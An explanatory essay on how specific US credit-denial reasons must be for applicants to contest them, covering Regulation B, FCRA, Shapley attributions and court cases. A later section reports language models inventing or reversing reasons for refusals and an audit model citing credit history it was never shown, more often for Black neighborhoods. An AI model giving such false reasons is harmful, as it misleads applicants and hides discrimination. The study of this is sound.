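# How specific an explanation of an automated decision must be for people to contest it

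## Credit denial notices and what it means to contest a decision

Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use computers to make many decisions about people, and a person refused this way often has a legal right to reasons. Those reasons can be true but too vague to act on. American consumer credit is the oldest large-scale test of how much detail is enough. Congress gave refused borrowers a right to specific reasons in 1976, when the larger lenders were adopting systems that score applicants by points. The reasons appear in an adverse action notice, which a lender must send when it refuses credit or worsens its terms.

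Suppose a bank refuses Dana Reed a credit card. It uses the sample letter for scored applications in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of model forms from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules on these notices. Reed reads that a scoring system gave points to the items in her application and that she did not earn enough. The letter lists four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on her credit bureau report, which are records of requests to see it, usually by lenders. It then gives the name and address of the credit bureau that compiled the report and states her rights to a free copy and to dispute its contents. Next come her credit score, the range of possible scores, and the key factors that lowered hers.

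Reed knows whom to write to, but little about how the bank reached its decision. She does not know how many inquiries the bank counted, how many it would have accepted, what occupation it recorded for her, or whether one of the four reasons mattered far more than the rest. She therefore cannot tell from the letter whether the bank made a mistake.

### Two statutes behind one letter

Two federal laws with different purposes led to that letter. One, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), forbids lenders to discriminate. When Congress passed it in 1974, it covered only sex and marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, signed on March 23 of that year, added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. They also created the right to reasons, which took effect a year later. Under the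 statute, a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a little more. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* says the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones for the refusal. A lender may not merely cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It must notify her within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice can either give the reasons or tell her that she may ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

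"Specific" has a narrow meaning here. According to the official comments in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do, and the lender does not have to write that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. (How a lender picks four out of a longer list, and how vague the courts have let them be, are subjects of their own.)

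The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates the files that credit bureaus keep on people. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article for bank compliance staff in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, explains that the act's notice duties apply to decisions about jobs and insurance as well as lending. For example, under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681k. Public record information for employment purposes*, a bureau that sends an employer damaging public records, such as arrests or court judgments, must either tell the person it is doing so or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date.

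The relevant section for Reed is § 1681m of the U.S. Code. When a lender bases a refusal wholly or partly on a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used. It must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days, that she can dispute its contents, and that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

The dispute follows the U.S. Code's *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. Reed writes to the bureau, which must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information during that time. Within five business days, the bureau must pass her complaint to whoever supplied the item. If the bureau finds that the item is wrong or incomplete, or cannot verify it, it must correct or delete the item. If the investigation does not settle the dispute, she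 can add a brief statement to her file, which the bureau may limit to a hundred words, and the bureau must note the dispute in later reports containing the item.

The two laws leave the explanation split between the lender, which knows why it refused but need not state the figures it used, and the credit bureau, which holds many of those figures but does not know why the lender refused. Before 1976 an applicant could get only the bureau's information. Representative Leonor Sullivan wrote in 1975 that many consumers went to the bureau after a refusal and found nothing in their record that anyone could consider adverse. Her views are in a file on the bill from President Ford's papers, the White House's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). In a memo urging Ford to sign the bill, the federal Office of Consumer Affairs argued that knowing the reasons for a refusal would make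 people's right to learn what the bureau held on them more meaningful and help them judge whether that information was accurate.

The CFPB treats disclosing the use of a credit report and giving the reasons for a denial as separate duties, so a lender that does only the first has not given a reason. If it refused credit because of unpaid debts on the report, it must state delinquent credit obligations as the reason. It also cannot rely on the key factors that lowered the bureau's score, because those explain the score and the lender must explain its own decision.

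Reed can therefore reconstruct part of what happened. She can order the report, count the inquiries and dispute any that she does not recognize, though her copy may differ from the one the bank saw because files change. There may be no file to order for "type of occupation" because the entry probably came from her own application, and a bank employee may have coded it wrongly. If a dispute succeeds, the bureau will, on request, send the correction to anyone who received the report in the previous six months (two years for employers). But neither § 1681i nor the notice rule in Regulation B requires the bank to reconsider its refusal, so in practice she applies again.

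### What Congress wanted the reasons for

The right to reasons nearly failed to become law. Sullivan's amendment lost in a House committee on an 18–18 tie, and the House bill went forward without it. The Senate banking committee included the right in its own version and, in a January 1976 report in the White House file, called it one of the most significant parts of the bill. The committee gave three purposes for the right. Lenders would be less likely to refuse credit on improper grounds if they knew they might have to explain the refusal. Applicants would learn where their credit standing was weak. If a lender had acted on wrong or inadequate information, the applicant would also have a chance to correct it.

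These purposes call for different information. To correct a mistake, a person has to spot it, which she can do only if she sees the value the lender used and knows where it came from. Reed knows where to look from the phrase "number of recent inquiries," but she would need the count the bank used, such as seven, to know whether the bank was wrong.

Teaching applicants requires different information. The committee's examples were short residence in an area, a recent change of job, and finances already overextended. Each shows the direction of the problem, which the later comments to Regulation B do not require, and an applicant could begin to act on any of them. But she would still not know how long she must have lived in the area. For that, she needs to know how far her record falls short of an acceptable one, which a correct figure from her own file does not show.

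Even a factor named without further detail may deter discrimination, because someone at the bank must have a lawful ground for the refusal and write it down before the letter goes out. The same factor is weak evidence of discrimination, which depends on how a lender treats one person compared with others, because a list of one applicant's shortcomings contains nothing about anyone else. For example, the 1976 amendments let lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the system does not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant. A 70-year-old who is refused credit cannot check that from four named factors. She would need to know how many points the system gives to each age.

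Congress let applicants seek a lender's credit-granting standards through a lawsuit. Section 706(j) of the amended Act provides that nothing in the law shields these standards from discovery, the procedure by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. The committee explained that the standards may be "relevant and necessary in particular actions". Lawmakers in 1976 therefore already provided for two levels of disclosure, a short list of reasons for everyone denied credit and the scoring rules for those who sue.

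The usefulness of those rules in a suit is now less certain. The Senate committee wanted courts and agencies to be free to look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that takes the opposite position. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the CFPB now reads the Act as not authorizing disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on a protected group. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers it unclear whether courts will agree. The duty to give reasons is not among the rule's main changes. But if the CFPB's reading prevails, an applicant who obtains a scorecard and shows that it disadvantages her group will have a weaker case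 than she would have had before.

The committee knowingly accepted a notice with little detail. Lenders had testified that written reasons in every case would be expensive, and consumer representatives had called the estimates inflated. As a compromise, the committee let lenders wait until an applicant asked for reasons. It did not want long personal letters either, so its bill required a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies, and in its report it accepted a short checklist. When the two chambers reconciled their bills, they replaced that definition with a requirement to give "the specific reasons". Checklists remained in use despite the stricter wording: the first of the CFPB sample forms is a page of boxes to tick, with entries such as "Length of employment" and "Unable to verify income". Such a form can deter discrimination and teach applicants a little, but it helps to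 correct mistakes only when the applicant can find the underlying figure somewhere else.

### Contesting and recourse

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong or unlawful and should be changed. Recourse is a change the person could make to get a different outcome next time, whether or not the first decision was right. In everyday talk, "doing something about" a refusal can mean either, and many notices do not distinguish between them.

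The sample letters that the Senate committee printed in 1976, now in the White House file, illustrate both recourse and contest. In one, the lender declines an applicant for too short a period of residence and invites him to apply again after "achieving additional residence and employment stability". This is recourse, because the lender treats its decision as correct and expects the applicant to change his circumstances. In another, the lender declines an applicant because his income falls below its minimum, then suggests that he may have income that was not on the application and offers to evaluate it if he writes in. This letter opens a contest, because the applicant can reply that the lender decided on an incomplete record.

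If four of Reed's seven inquiries belong to a stranger with a similar name, she has grounds to contest the decision. If all seven are hers, the total is accurate, and she can wait until the older ones no longer count. She could also contest the rule, on the ground that shopping around for a cheap loan should not mark anyone as a bad risk. Advice to "limit new credit applications" may be excellent, but it helps only if the inquiries are hers and she chooses to wait. It can mislead someone whose bank had its facts wrong, who may then spend six months trying to repair a record of another person's applications.

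### Levels of detail

The phrase "a specific reason" covers a wide range of disclosures, which are easier to compare on a scale. The figures below are invented and assume that Reed's bank uses a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and compares the total with a pass mark.

| Level of detail | What the lender discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The outcome only | "We are unable to approve your application." |
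| 1 | A named factor | "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report." |
| 2 | The factor, the value used and its source | "The bureau's report of March 3 showed seven inquiries in the past six months." |
| 3 | What change would have altered the outcome | "With three inquiries and nothing else different, we would have approved you." |
| 4 | Points or weights | "Seven inquiries earned you 5 points out of a possible 40; your total was 188, and the pass mark is 200." |
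| 5 | The full rule and data, enough to recompute the result | "We enclose the whole scorecard and every entry we used for you, so that you can add up the total yourself." |

Regulation B prohibits level 0 explanations and requires only level 1. The FCRA requires level 2 for the bureau score, since the lender must disclose the score it used and where it came from. For other items from the bureau, the FCRA lets applicants look up the values themselves.

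A higher level does not always include the information in the level below it. Reed learns from the level 4 sentence that she fell 12 points short, but not what number of inquiries would have earned her those points. The level 3 sentence gives a number that would have been low enough, but doesn't show how many points she lost because of her occupation. Only level 5 fully explains how the bank reached its result, and even then she would need other applicants' records to find out whether the scorecard predicts repayment or treats groups alike.

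The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters a good deal to anyone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose Reed actually had five inquiries, which would have earned her 10 points. Level 2 lets her find the error. Correcting it makes her file more accurate, but her new total of 193 is still below the pass mark, so the refusal stands. With level 2 alone, she could not have known this before spending a month on the dispute.

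In 1976 the argument against detailed explanations was mainly about paperwork. The debate now centers on three other risks, all of which are said to grow with the level of detail. The first is that a rival who collects enough detailed explanations might be able to copy a lender's scorecard without paying to develop its own. The second is that lenders build their models from the records of past customers, and an explanation that draws on those records may reveal personal data about them. The third is gaming, in which applicants change what a system measures without changing what it is meant to measure. If Reed learns that inquiries lower her score, she can stop applying for credit for six months and pass, even though she has no more money to repay the bank than she had before.

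## How a score is turned into a short list of reasons

A lender with a scorecard refuses people because their total is too low, but it has to name factors in its notice. To choose those factors, the lender must decide which of the applicant's points count as low and whom to compare the applicant with.

The lender must also know which part of its process produced the refusal, since many lenders combine a scorecard with fixed rules and review by an employee. Under the CFPB's official comments, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. If a rule excludes everyone with a bankruptcy, the notice must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If the applicant passed the scorecard and an employee then turned her down, the reasons must be things the employee looked at. If her score fell in a gray band and an employee then turned her down, the notice must give reasons from both the scorecard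 and the employee's review. The lender has to choose reasons from the scorecard only when the score plays a part in the refusal.

### Two lawful lists from one scorecard

In an invented example, a bank's scorecard has five factors and a pass mark of 200, and an applicant, Paul Novak, scores 165. The comments describe two acceptable ways to choose which reasons to give him. The bank can compare his points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Either way, it names the factors on which he fell furthest below the average.

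| Factor | Novak | Average just above the pass mark | Novak's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Novak's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 60 | 5 | 80 | 25 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 20 | 38 | 18 | 42 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Time in job | 40 | 34 | none | 37 | none |
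| Total | 165 | 202 | 37 | 235 | 70 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method selects card balances and length of credit history, while the second selects payment history and card balances. Both lists are lawful, and the comments don't require the bank to tell Novak which method it used.

The lists differ because people who barely pass tend to have weak payment records. Novak's record is only 5 points worse than theirs, so it does little to explain why they got credit and he did not. But it is his biggest weakness compared with the whole pool of applicants. The choice of comparison group matters if his file contains a mistake, such as a late payment that belongs to somebody else. Only the second list would give him a reason to check his payment history.

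If the list had four reasons instead of two, both methods would name the same four factors, because Novak is above average only on time in job. The methods therefore disagree partly because the list is short. With a scorecard of fifteen factors, they could disagree even if the list had four reasons.

The comments also allow any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either of these two. This test is loose because the two approved methods can give different leading reasons, and a lender could choose the method with the least awkward results. The lender may calculate the averages when it develops the scorecard, so the people in the comparison may have applied years earlier.

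Finally, the lender translates each chosen factor into a reason code, a short standard phrase that often has a number. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the nonprofit research center FinRegLab, that broad standard phrases reduce a lender's legal uncertainty and help it avoid revealing how it assesses risk. These phrases are also often easier to understand than the technical names of a model's inputs.

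### Dividing a score that does not add up

Novak's shortfalls are easy to calculate because a scorecard adds points, and each factor earns the same points whatever the others are. In many machine-learning models, such as neural networks and gradient-boosted models (which combine many small decision trees), a factor's effect can depend on the others. High card balances might matter little for someone with a long credit history but a great deal for someone with a short one. Lenders then have no fixed number of points to subtract, so they use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs.

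Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, set out one such procedure for credit refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They compare the refused applicant with a reference profile, a real or average applicant whom the model would approve. They calculate how much worse the refused applicant's score is, then divide that gap among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default, so a higher score means a riskier applicant.

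With two factors, write *d* for the refused applicant's values, *a* for the approved reference's values and *f* for the model's log-odds. The first factor's share of the gap is:

E₁ = ½ [f(d₁, d₂) − f(a₁, d₂)] + ½ [f(d₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of the first factor when the second factor has the refused applicant's value, and the other bracket is its effect when the second factor has the reference's value. The formula averages these two effects, which differ if the factors interact.

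With more factors, the procedure starts from the reference profile, switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch adds. It then averages those additions over every possible order of switching. The result is the baseline Shapley value, a version of a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For factor *k* out of *K* factors:

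Eₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The term f(S) is the log-odds for a hybrid applicant who has the refused person's values for the factors in *S* and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those factors switch before *k*. The shares always add up to the whole gap. A model with 20 factors has about a million hybrids, a number Nair and colleagues consider manageable.

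The Shapley formula reduces to simple subtraction on an ordinary scorecard. Novak loses 18 points for his balances compared with applicants who barely passed, regardless of the order in which the factors are switched. The two methods in the official comments are therefore, in effect, Shapley attributions with different reference profiles.

### Grouping related inputs

When a machine-learning model uses several measures of the same thing, they can displace other reasons from a notice. Nair and colleagues show this with a model trained on 50,000 simulated credit card customers. The model used ten inputs and refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 86%. The four largest contributions to the gap were accounts 30 days late (31%), the amount past due (29%), the age of the applicant's oldest credit account (26%) and accounts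 60 days late (17%). In a notice listing these four reasons, three would be about late payments.

When the researchers combined the ten inputs into five groups, late payments accounted for 76% of the gap and age of credit for 30%. These add up to more than 100% because other groups counted slightly in the applicant's favor. The applicant would therefore be given two reasons rather than four. Grouping also avoids impossible combinations of inputs. Switching one input at a time could produce an applicant with no late accounts but a large amount past due, and the model's predictions for such an applicant are unreliable because its training data contained none.

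A lender cannot get the same result by calculating each input's share separately and adding the shares up. In this example, the two measures of debt together contributed −0.17 when treated separately and −0.33 when treated as a group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' values. They also identify a drawback of grouping. A group for revolving credit may contain the applicant's balance, credit limit and utilization (the balance divided by the limit), and the group's share does not show which of these the notice should name. An applicant needs that information if the credit bureau has recorded the wrong limit.

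Nair and colleagues would restrict the model as well as the explanation. The predicted risk should never fall when a factor that experts expect to raise risk, such as the number of late payments, increases. The prediction also should not jump at a threshold, because two nearly identical applicants on either side would then get different results, with no sensible reason to give the one who was refused. Ordinary scorecards can be criticized for such jumps too, since they often give points by bands.

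### Choosing the reference profile

The Shapley formula does not determine whom to compare the applicant with. Lenders commonly use a profile with the best or nearly the best value on every factor, according to Nair and colleagues, who consider the median more reasonable. Another option is the approved profile closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest changes that would have been enough for approval. But this profile differs from person to person, so a lender might find it hard to explain to many customers. In their own example, Nair and colleagues use the 75th percentile of each input, which gives a reference profile with a default probability of 1.6%, far below the 25% limit.

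Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine this procedure, for which Wells Fargo later filed a patent application. They argue that the reference should be close to the pass mark. A notice has to explain why the lender refused someone rather than approving them, and an applicant who passed easily is a poor guide to what approval required. The first method in the official comments uses the same kind of comparison. Congress also wanted notices to teach applicants where they fell short, and they fell short of the pass mark, not of an excellent record. This is a strong argument for good practice but a weaker reading of the law, because the second official method compares people with all applicants.

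A lender that follows this advice still has choices to make, such as which approved applicants to compare a refused applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit bureau records, trained a gradient-boosted model on them, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, first choosing them at random and then taking those most similar to the applicant. Changing the comparison group in this way changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

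Errors in the model mattered much less. The researchers had created the data, so they knew the true risk for every record and could repeat the attribution using it in place of the model's score. The model's leading reason matched the true one for 93% of applicants when the reference group stayed the same.

One refused applicant had recently been at least 90 days late on an account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76, which other factors partly offset, and revolving credit contributed almost nothing. That group also used 53% of its credit on average, but only about half its members had ever paid late. In the similar group, everyone had paid late, but average credit use was 27%. Revolving credit became the leading reason, at 1.14, and late payments contributed only 0.61. The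 applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large.

When the applicant was compared with the random group, the second-largest contribution came from the age of the file, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built an unusual pattern into the simulation, in which a younger file lowers risk for people with high balances, so the contribution was accurate for that model. But the notice could lawfully give only "length of credit history" as the reason, which the applicant would almost certainly take to mean the history was too short.

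Sudjianto and Burakov also separate how much a factor contributes to the score from how much it adds to what is known about risk. If someone's late payments are already known, high utilization may add little new information about whether they will default, even when it accounts for much of the gap. In the simulation, revolving credit contributed 0.42 to the gap on average, but added only 0.19 to the evidence of default once everything else was known. They say the second figure is not a reason for a refusal. It could still help someone argue that the lender gives a factor too much weight, but no notice contains it.

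### Factors that count only together

Interactions create a problem that a better reference profile does not solve. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a refused applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, independently of other factors.

Short history adds 4 when it switches after high utilization, which happens in half of the possible orders, and nothing when it switches before. Its Shapley value is therefore 2, as is that of high utilization. A notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, whose values are 3 and 2.5. Yet correcting either short history or high utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the bureau had the applicant's utilization wrong, nothing in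 the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

If the lender instead ranked each factor by what would happen if it alone changed, the notice could omit a penalty altogether. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and the applicant is bad on both. Correcting one factor leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives both factors zero. If the penalty is 4, the Shapley values are again 2 and 2, so the same values can describe an applicant who needs to correct one factor or one who needs to correct both.

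Four reasons would cover all four weaknesses in the first example. A notice can't list every factor when a model has more factors than the notice has lines, which is common with machine learning.

### Competing measures of faithfulness

A faithful explanation accurately reports what the model did in this case. This is hard for a lender to check because researchers have devised many measures of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that three well-known ones can give opposite rankings of the same two explanations. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score changes when the named factors are removed. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the named factors are kept. Explanation infidelity applies to numerical shares rather than lists, and measures how badly the shares predict how the score changes when the inputs change.

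The first two measures give different results for the example with four weaknesses. The versions in the table, adapted to credit, replace a factor with the reference's value instead of deleting it. The applicant's total gap is 9.5.

| Two reasons on the notice | Drop in log-odds if both are corrected | Gap that remains if only these two are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
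| High utilization and late payments | 7 | 3 |

The second notice is better on comprehensiveness, because correcting its two factors would remove more of the gap, but the first is better on sufficiency, because its factors account for more of the gap on their own. The Shapley shares are also inaccurate for one of the changes that infidelity could test. They assign 2 to high utilization, but correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4.

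Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness to the model's behavior is necessary but not sufficient, because a list of factors is ambiguous. It could mean "these factors were enough to sink the application" or "without these factors it would have done much better". They think the explanation's purpose should determine which claim to test, and that how to treat joint effects in credit notices remains an open question. The second claim is more useful to someone looking for errors, since it directs attention to the entries whose correction would matter most. The official comments require accurate principal reasons but do not specify which claim applies or define "principal" for factors that interact.

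### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

FinRegLab used real credit records to test how well the available tools explain refusals. The study first appeared in 2022 and covers tools and models of that period. Blattner and colleagues took 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies' tools and four open-source versions each had to pick four inputs that explained each refusal.

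Most of the tools used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values. The others used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions for people similar to the applicant and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation.

In one test, the researchers looked for the person most similar to each refused applicant on the four chosen inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should have refused that person too. In the other, they improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The tests roughly correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, respectively. The table shows average results for the complex models, some of which had hundreds of inputs.

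| How the tool chose four inputs | Most similar person approved | Applicants approved after the four inputs improved |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions toward refusal | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance on these models, though it did much better on a simple one. Some SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contribution and ignored its direction, so they could list something that had counted in the applicant's favor as a reason. With the worst of these tools, the most similar person was approved 24% of the time.

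The 4% figure makes the best tools look somewhat better than they are. Two people who match on four inputs usually resemble each other on related ones too, so some of the effect measured for the four comes from those related inputs. The second test changes only the four, and even with the best tool, this turned only 15% of refusals into approvals. Some applicants were far from the threshold, and in a model with hundreds of inputs, each one has a small effect. An accurate list of reasons may therefore do little to show someone how to get approved.

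The study did not test how lenders turn the chosen inputs into reason codes, because the company that supplied the data required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs. Blattner and colleagues note that this step may reduce information about hundreds or thousands of inputs to four phrases. For example, a traditional model might have one input for late mortgage payments, while a machine-learning model separates payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late. The researchers also had no independent record of the true reasons, so they could show that some tools did better than others, and better than chance, but not that any tool had identified the true reasons.

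### Turning shares into sentences

Lenders could replace the standard phrases with prose written by a language model. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five such models on 400 unfavorable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. Each language model received the person's details, averages for people with favorable outcomes, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and had to explain the decision in up to 250 words.

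A prose explanation can be far more specific than a reason code. One explanation for a loan applicant listed a 48-month repayment period as counting against the application and gave the average request among approved applicants, about 18 months. An applicant who had requested 24 months would see the mistake from this explanation, but not from the reason code "length of loan" alone.

But the explanations were sometimes false. All five models usually reported the person's details correctly, with overall accuracy between 93% and nearly 100%. They were less accurate about whether a factor had helped or hurt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.4%, but GPT-4o mini only 71.2%. Accuracy generally rose with price, so newer and stronger models may make fewer of these errors. An institution that uses a small model to save money or keep data in-house should expect more of them.

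In 86% of the errors about direction, the language model cited a factor in the person's favor as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call statements that sound reasonable but contradict the attribution "plausible falsehoods". In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favor. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it associated longer experience with being a better candidate. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so women received the false reason more often. It sometimes also misstated facts, writing that employees with outside job offers had few.

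Part of the problem was that the researchers chose the three inputs with the largest SHAP values regardless of direction, which also weakened some of the tools in FinRegLab's tests. In a third of the school cases, all three inputs had counted in the student's favor, and two of the models invented drawbacks to explain the decision. An American lender only has to report factors that counted against the applicant, so it could give the language model only those. This would remove the main source of these errors, though some would remain.

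A language model that makes the decision itself may have no attribution to check its stated reasons against. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models that assess mortgage applications, compared versions of the same applications set in different neighborhoods. For applications in Georgia, it reports that Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history 52.6% of the time when the neighborhood was Black and 45.9% when it was white. The prompt contained no credit information. A lender that put this reason in a notice would break the rule that reasons must describe factors it considered, and an applicant who ordered her credit report to find the problem would be checking a record that played no part in the decision.

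## Why many notices say too little to act on

A lender can know exactly which factors led it to reject an application and still send a letter that the applicant can't use. The stated reason may be so broad that she can't tell which entry to check. The letter may name the right factor without explaining how it affected the decision. Or an employee may tick the closest reason on a printed form because the real one isn't listed. Regulation B forbids the first and third of these failures, but it doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor affected the decision.

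| What goes wrong | Example | What the applicant cannot tell | Under Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is too broad | "Credit references are insufficient" | Which entry to check | Forbidden, though courts disagree about how broad is too broad |
| The factor is correct but has no direction | "Type of bank accounts" | What type the lender prefers | Allowed |
| The lender ticks the nearest box | "Insufficient credit references", when only bank references counted | That the real factor is a different one | Forbidden |

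The notes to the sample forms prohibit lenders from ticking a box that only approximates the real factor. In the notes' example, a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". An applicant who received the broader phrase might collect finance company references, which the lender would ignore. If the form doesn't list the real factor, the lender must amend the form or tick "other" and write the factor in.

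A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, even when the factor is puzzling. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an acceptable reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. She would probably guess that her car was too old, but the lender does not have to confirm it.

Broad labels are harder to police, because the law requires "specific" reasons without defining how broad a phrase may be. The CFPB's advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help gives lenders another reason to use broad labels, since a lender with six weak factors to report can fit them into four lines by choosing vaguer phrases. In the 1980s, two courts disagreed about when a phrase is too vague.

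### A car loan and a store card

In September 1980 Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old homeowner with two sales jobs, applied at a New Orleans dealership to borrow $12,000 toward a $15,000 BMW. The application went to General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), where employees judged applications without a scorecard. The credit supervisor thought Fischl's credit history was too short and thin, and saw no record of sustained monthly payments as large as those on the car would be. GMAC's rejection letter gave one reason, "credit references are insufficient". It also marked the section on outside information as inapplicable, although GMAC had used a credit bureau's report.

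That report wrongly listed one of Fischl's current jobs as a past one and recorded his Sears account, which was in good standing, as an inquiry. The Sears account was directly relevant to how much credit history he had. Fischl was also paying $564.80 a month on a mortgage, which GMAC's method ignored. If GMAC had told him it found no comparable monthly payments, he could have argued that the mortgage should count. The phrase in the letter gave him no reason to mention either the mortgage or Sears.

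Fischl called GMAC and got a fuller explanation. Soon afterward, he borrowed the same amount from a local bank at a lower rate. He then sued GMAC and lost at trial. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that judgment in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983).

The court rejected GMAC's reason on two grounds. First, it compared GMAC's phrase with "insufficient credit references", then a box on the official sample form. The judges thought the official wording suggested too few references, while GMAC's suggested that something was wrong with the ones Fischl had. Second, they held that the notice would have failed even if the two phrases meant the same thing. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that "many things" could come under the phrase. Fischl therefore could not use it to improve his application, correct misinformation or guard against discrimination,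 the purposes the Senate committee had given for the right to reasons. GMAC's explanation by telephone did not make up for the inadequate letter.

The Fifth Circuit cited a 1979 consent judgment, obtained by the Justice Department, that barred the retailer Montgomery Ward from giving "insufficient credit references" as a reason without stating how they were insufficient.

Sara Higgins applied for a J.C. Penney credit card in September 1984. Penney refused her and, when she asked why, wrote that her score was too low. It named three factors that had affected the score most: "credit bureau/delinquent history," "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references." Penney did not tell her that its system favored applicants with checking accounts over those who, like her, had only savings accounts, or that she had lost points for lacking a major bank card or gas card. She wrote twice for more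 information and got the same form letter both times.

In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), the US District Court for eastern Missouri ruled for Penney but called the case "a close question". The judge thought Penney's reasons, viewed in the abstract, were arguably not informative enough for what Congress intended. But the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B before the CFPB existed, had approved reasons about as specific, and the court had to defer to the Board. Without the Board's rules, the judge would probably have found a violation.

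The judge also considered how Higgins had used the reasons. In both of her letters to Penney she denied having a history of late payments, so "delinquent history" had evidently let her focus her challenge. The judge found the other two reasons less obviously sufficient, but thought that Higgins, who knew she had only a savings account, should have suspected that a lender would dislike her limited financial background. The judge acknowledged that this took some deduction, which the Board's rules allowed.

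### Which court had the better test

The Missouri court refused to follow *Fischl*, partly because it thought the appeals court had required lenders to copy the official form word for word. That criticism is fair, since few applicants would notice a difference between "insufficient credit references" and "credit references are insufficient", and neither phrase would have led Fischl to the Sears account.

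The Missouri court also objected that *Fischl* contradicted the Board's rule that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted. The conflict is smaller than the court suggested, because a lender can say which factors it used without saying how they counted. GMAC had considered the length of Fischl's credit history and the size of his past payments, but its letter named neither. It could have complied with both the ruling and the rule by writing "length of credit history" and "size of past monthly payments". A year after *Fischl*, the Fifth Circuit itself accepted "due to past payment record" in *O'Dowd v. South Central Bell*.

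In places, though, the Fifth Circuit asked for more than Regulation B requires. It objected that Fischl did not know GMAC's minimum standards and could not turn the reason GMAC gave into "concrete criteria". To meet that objection, a lender would have to disclose its thresholds, which the regulation has never required.

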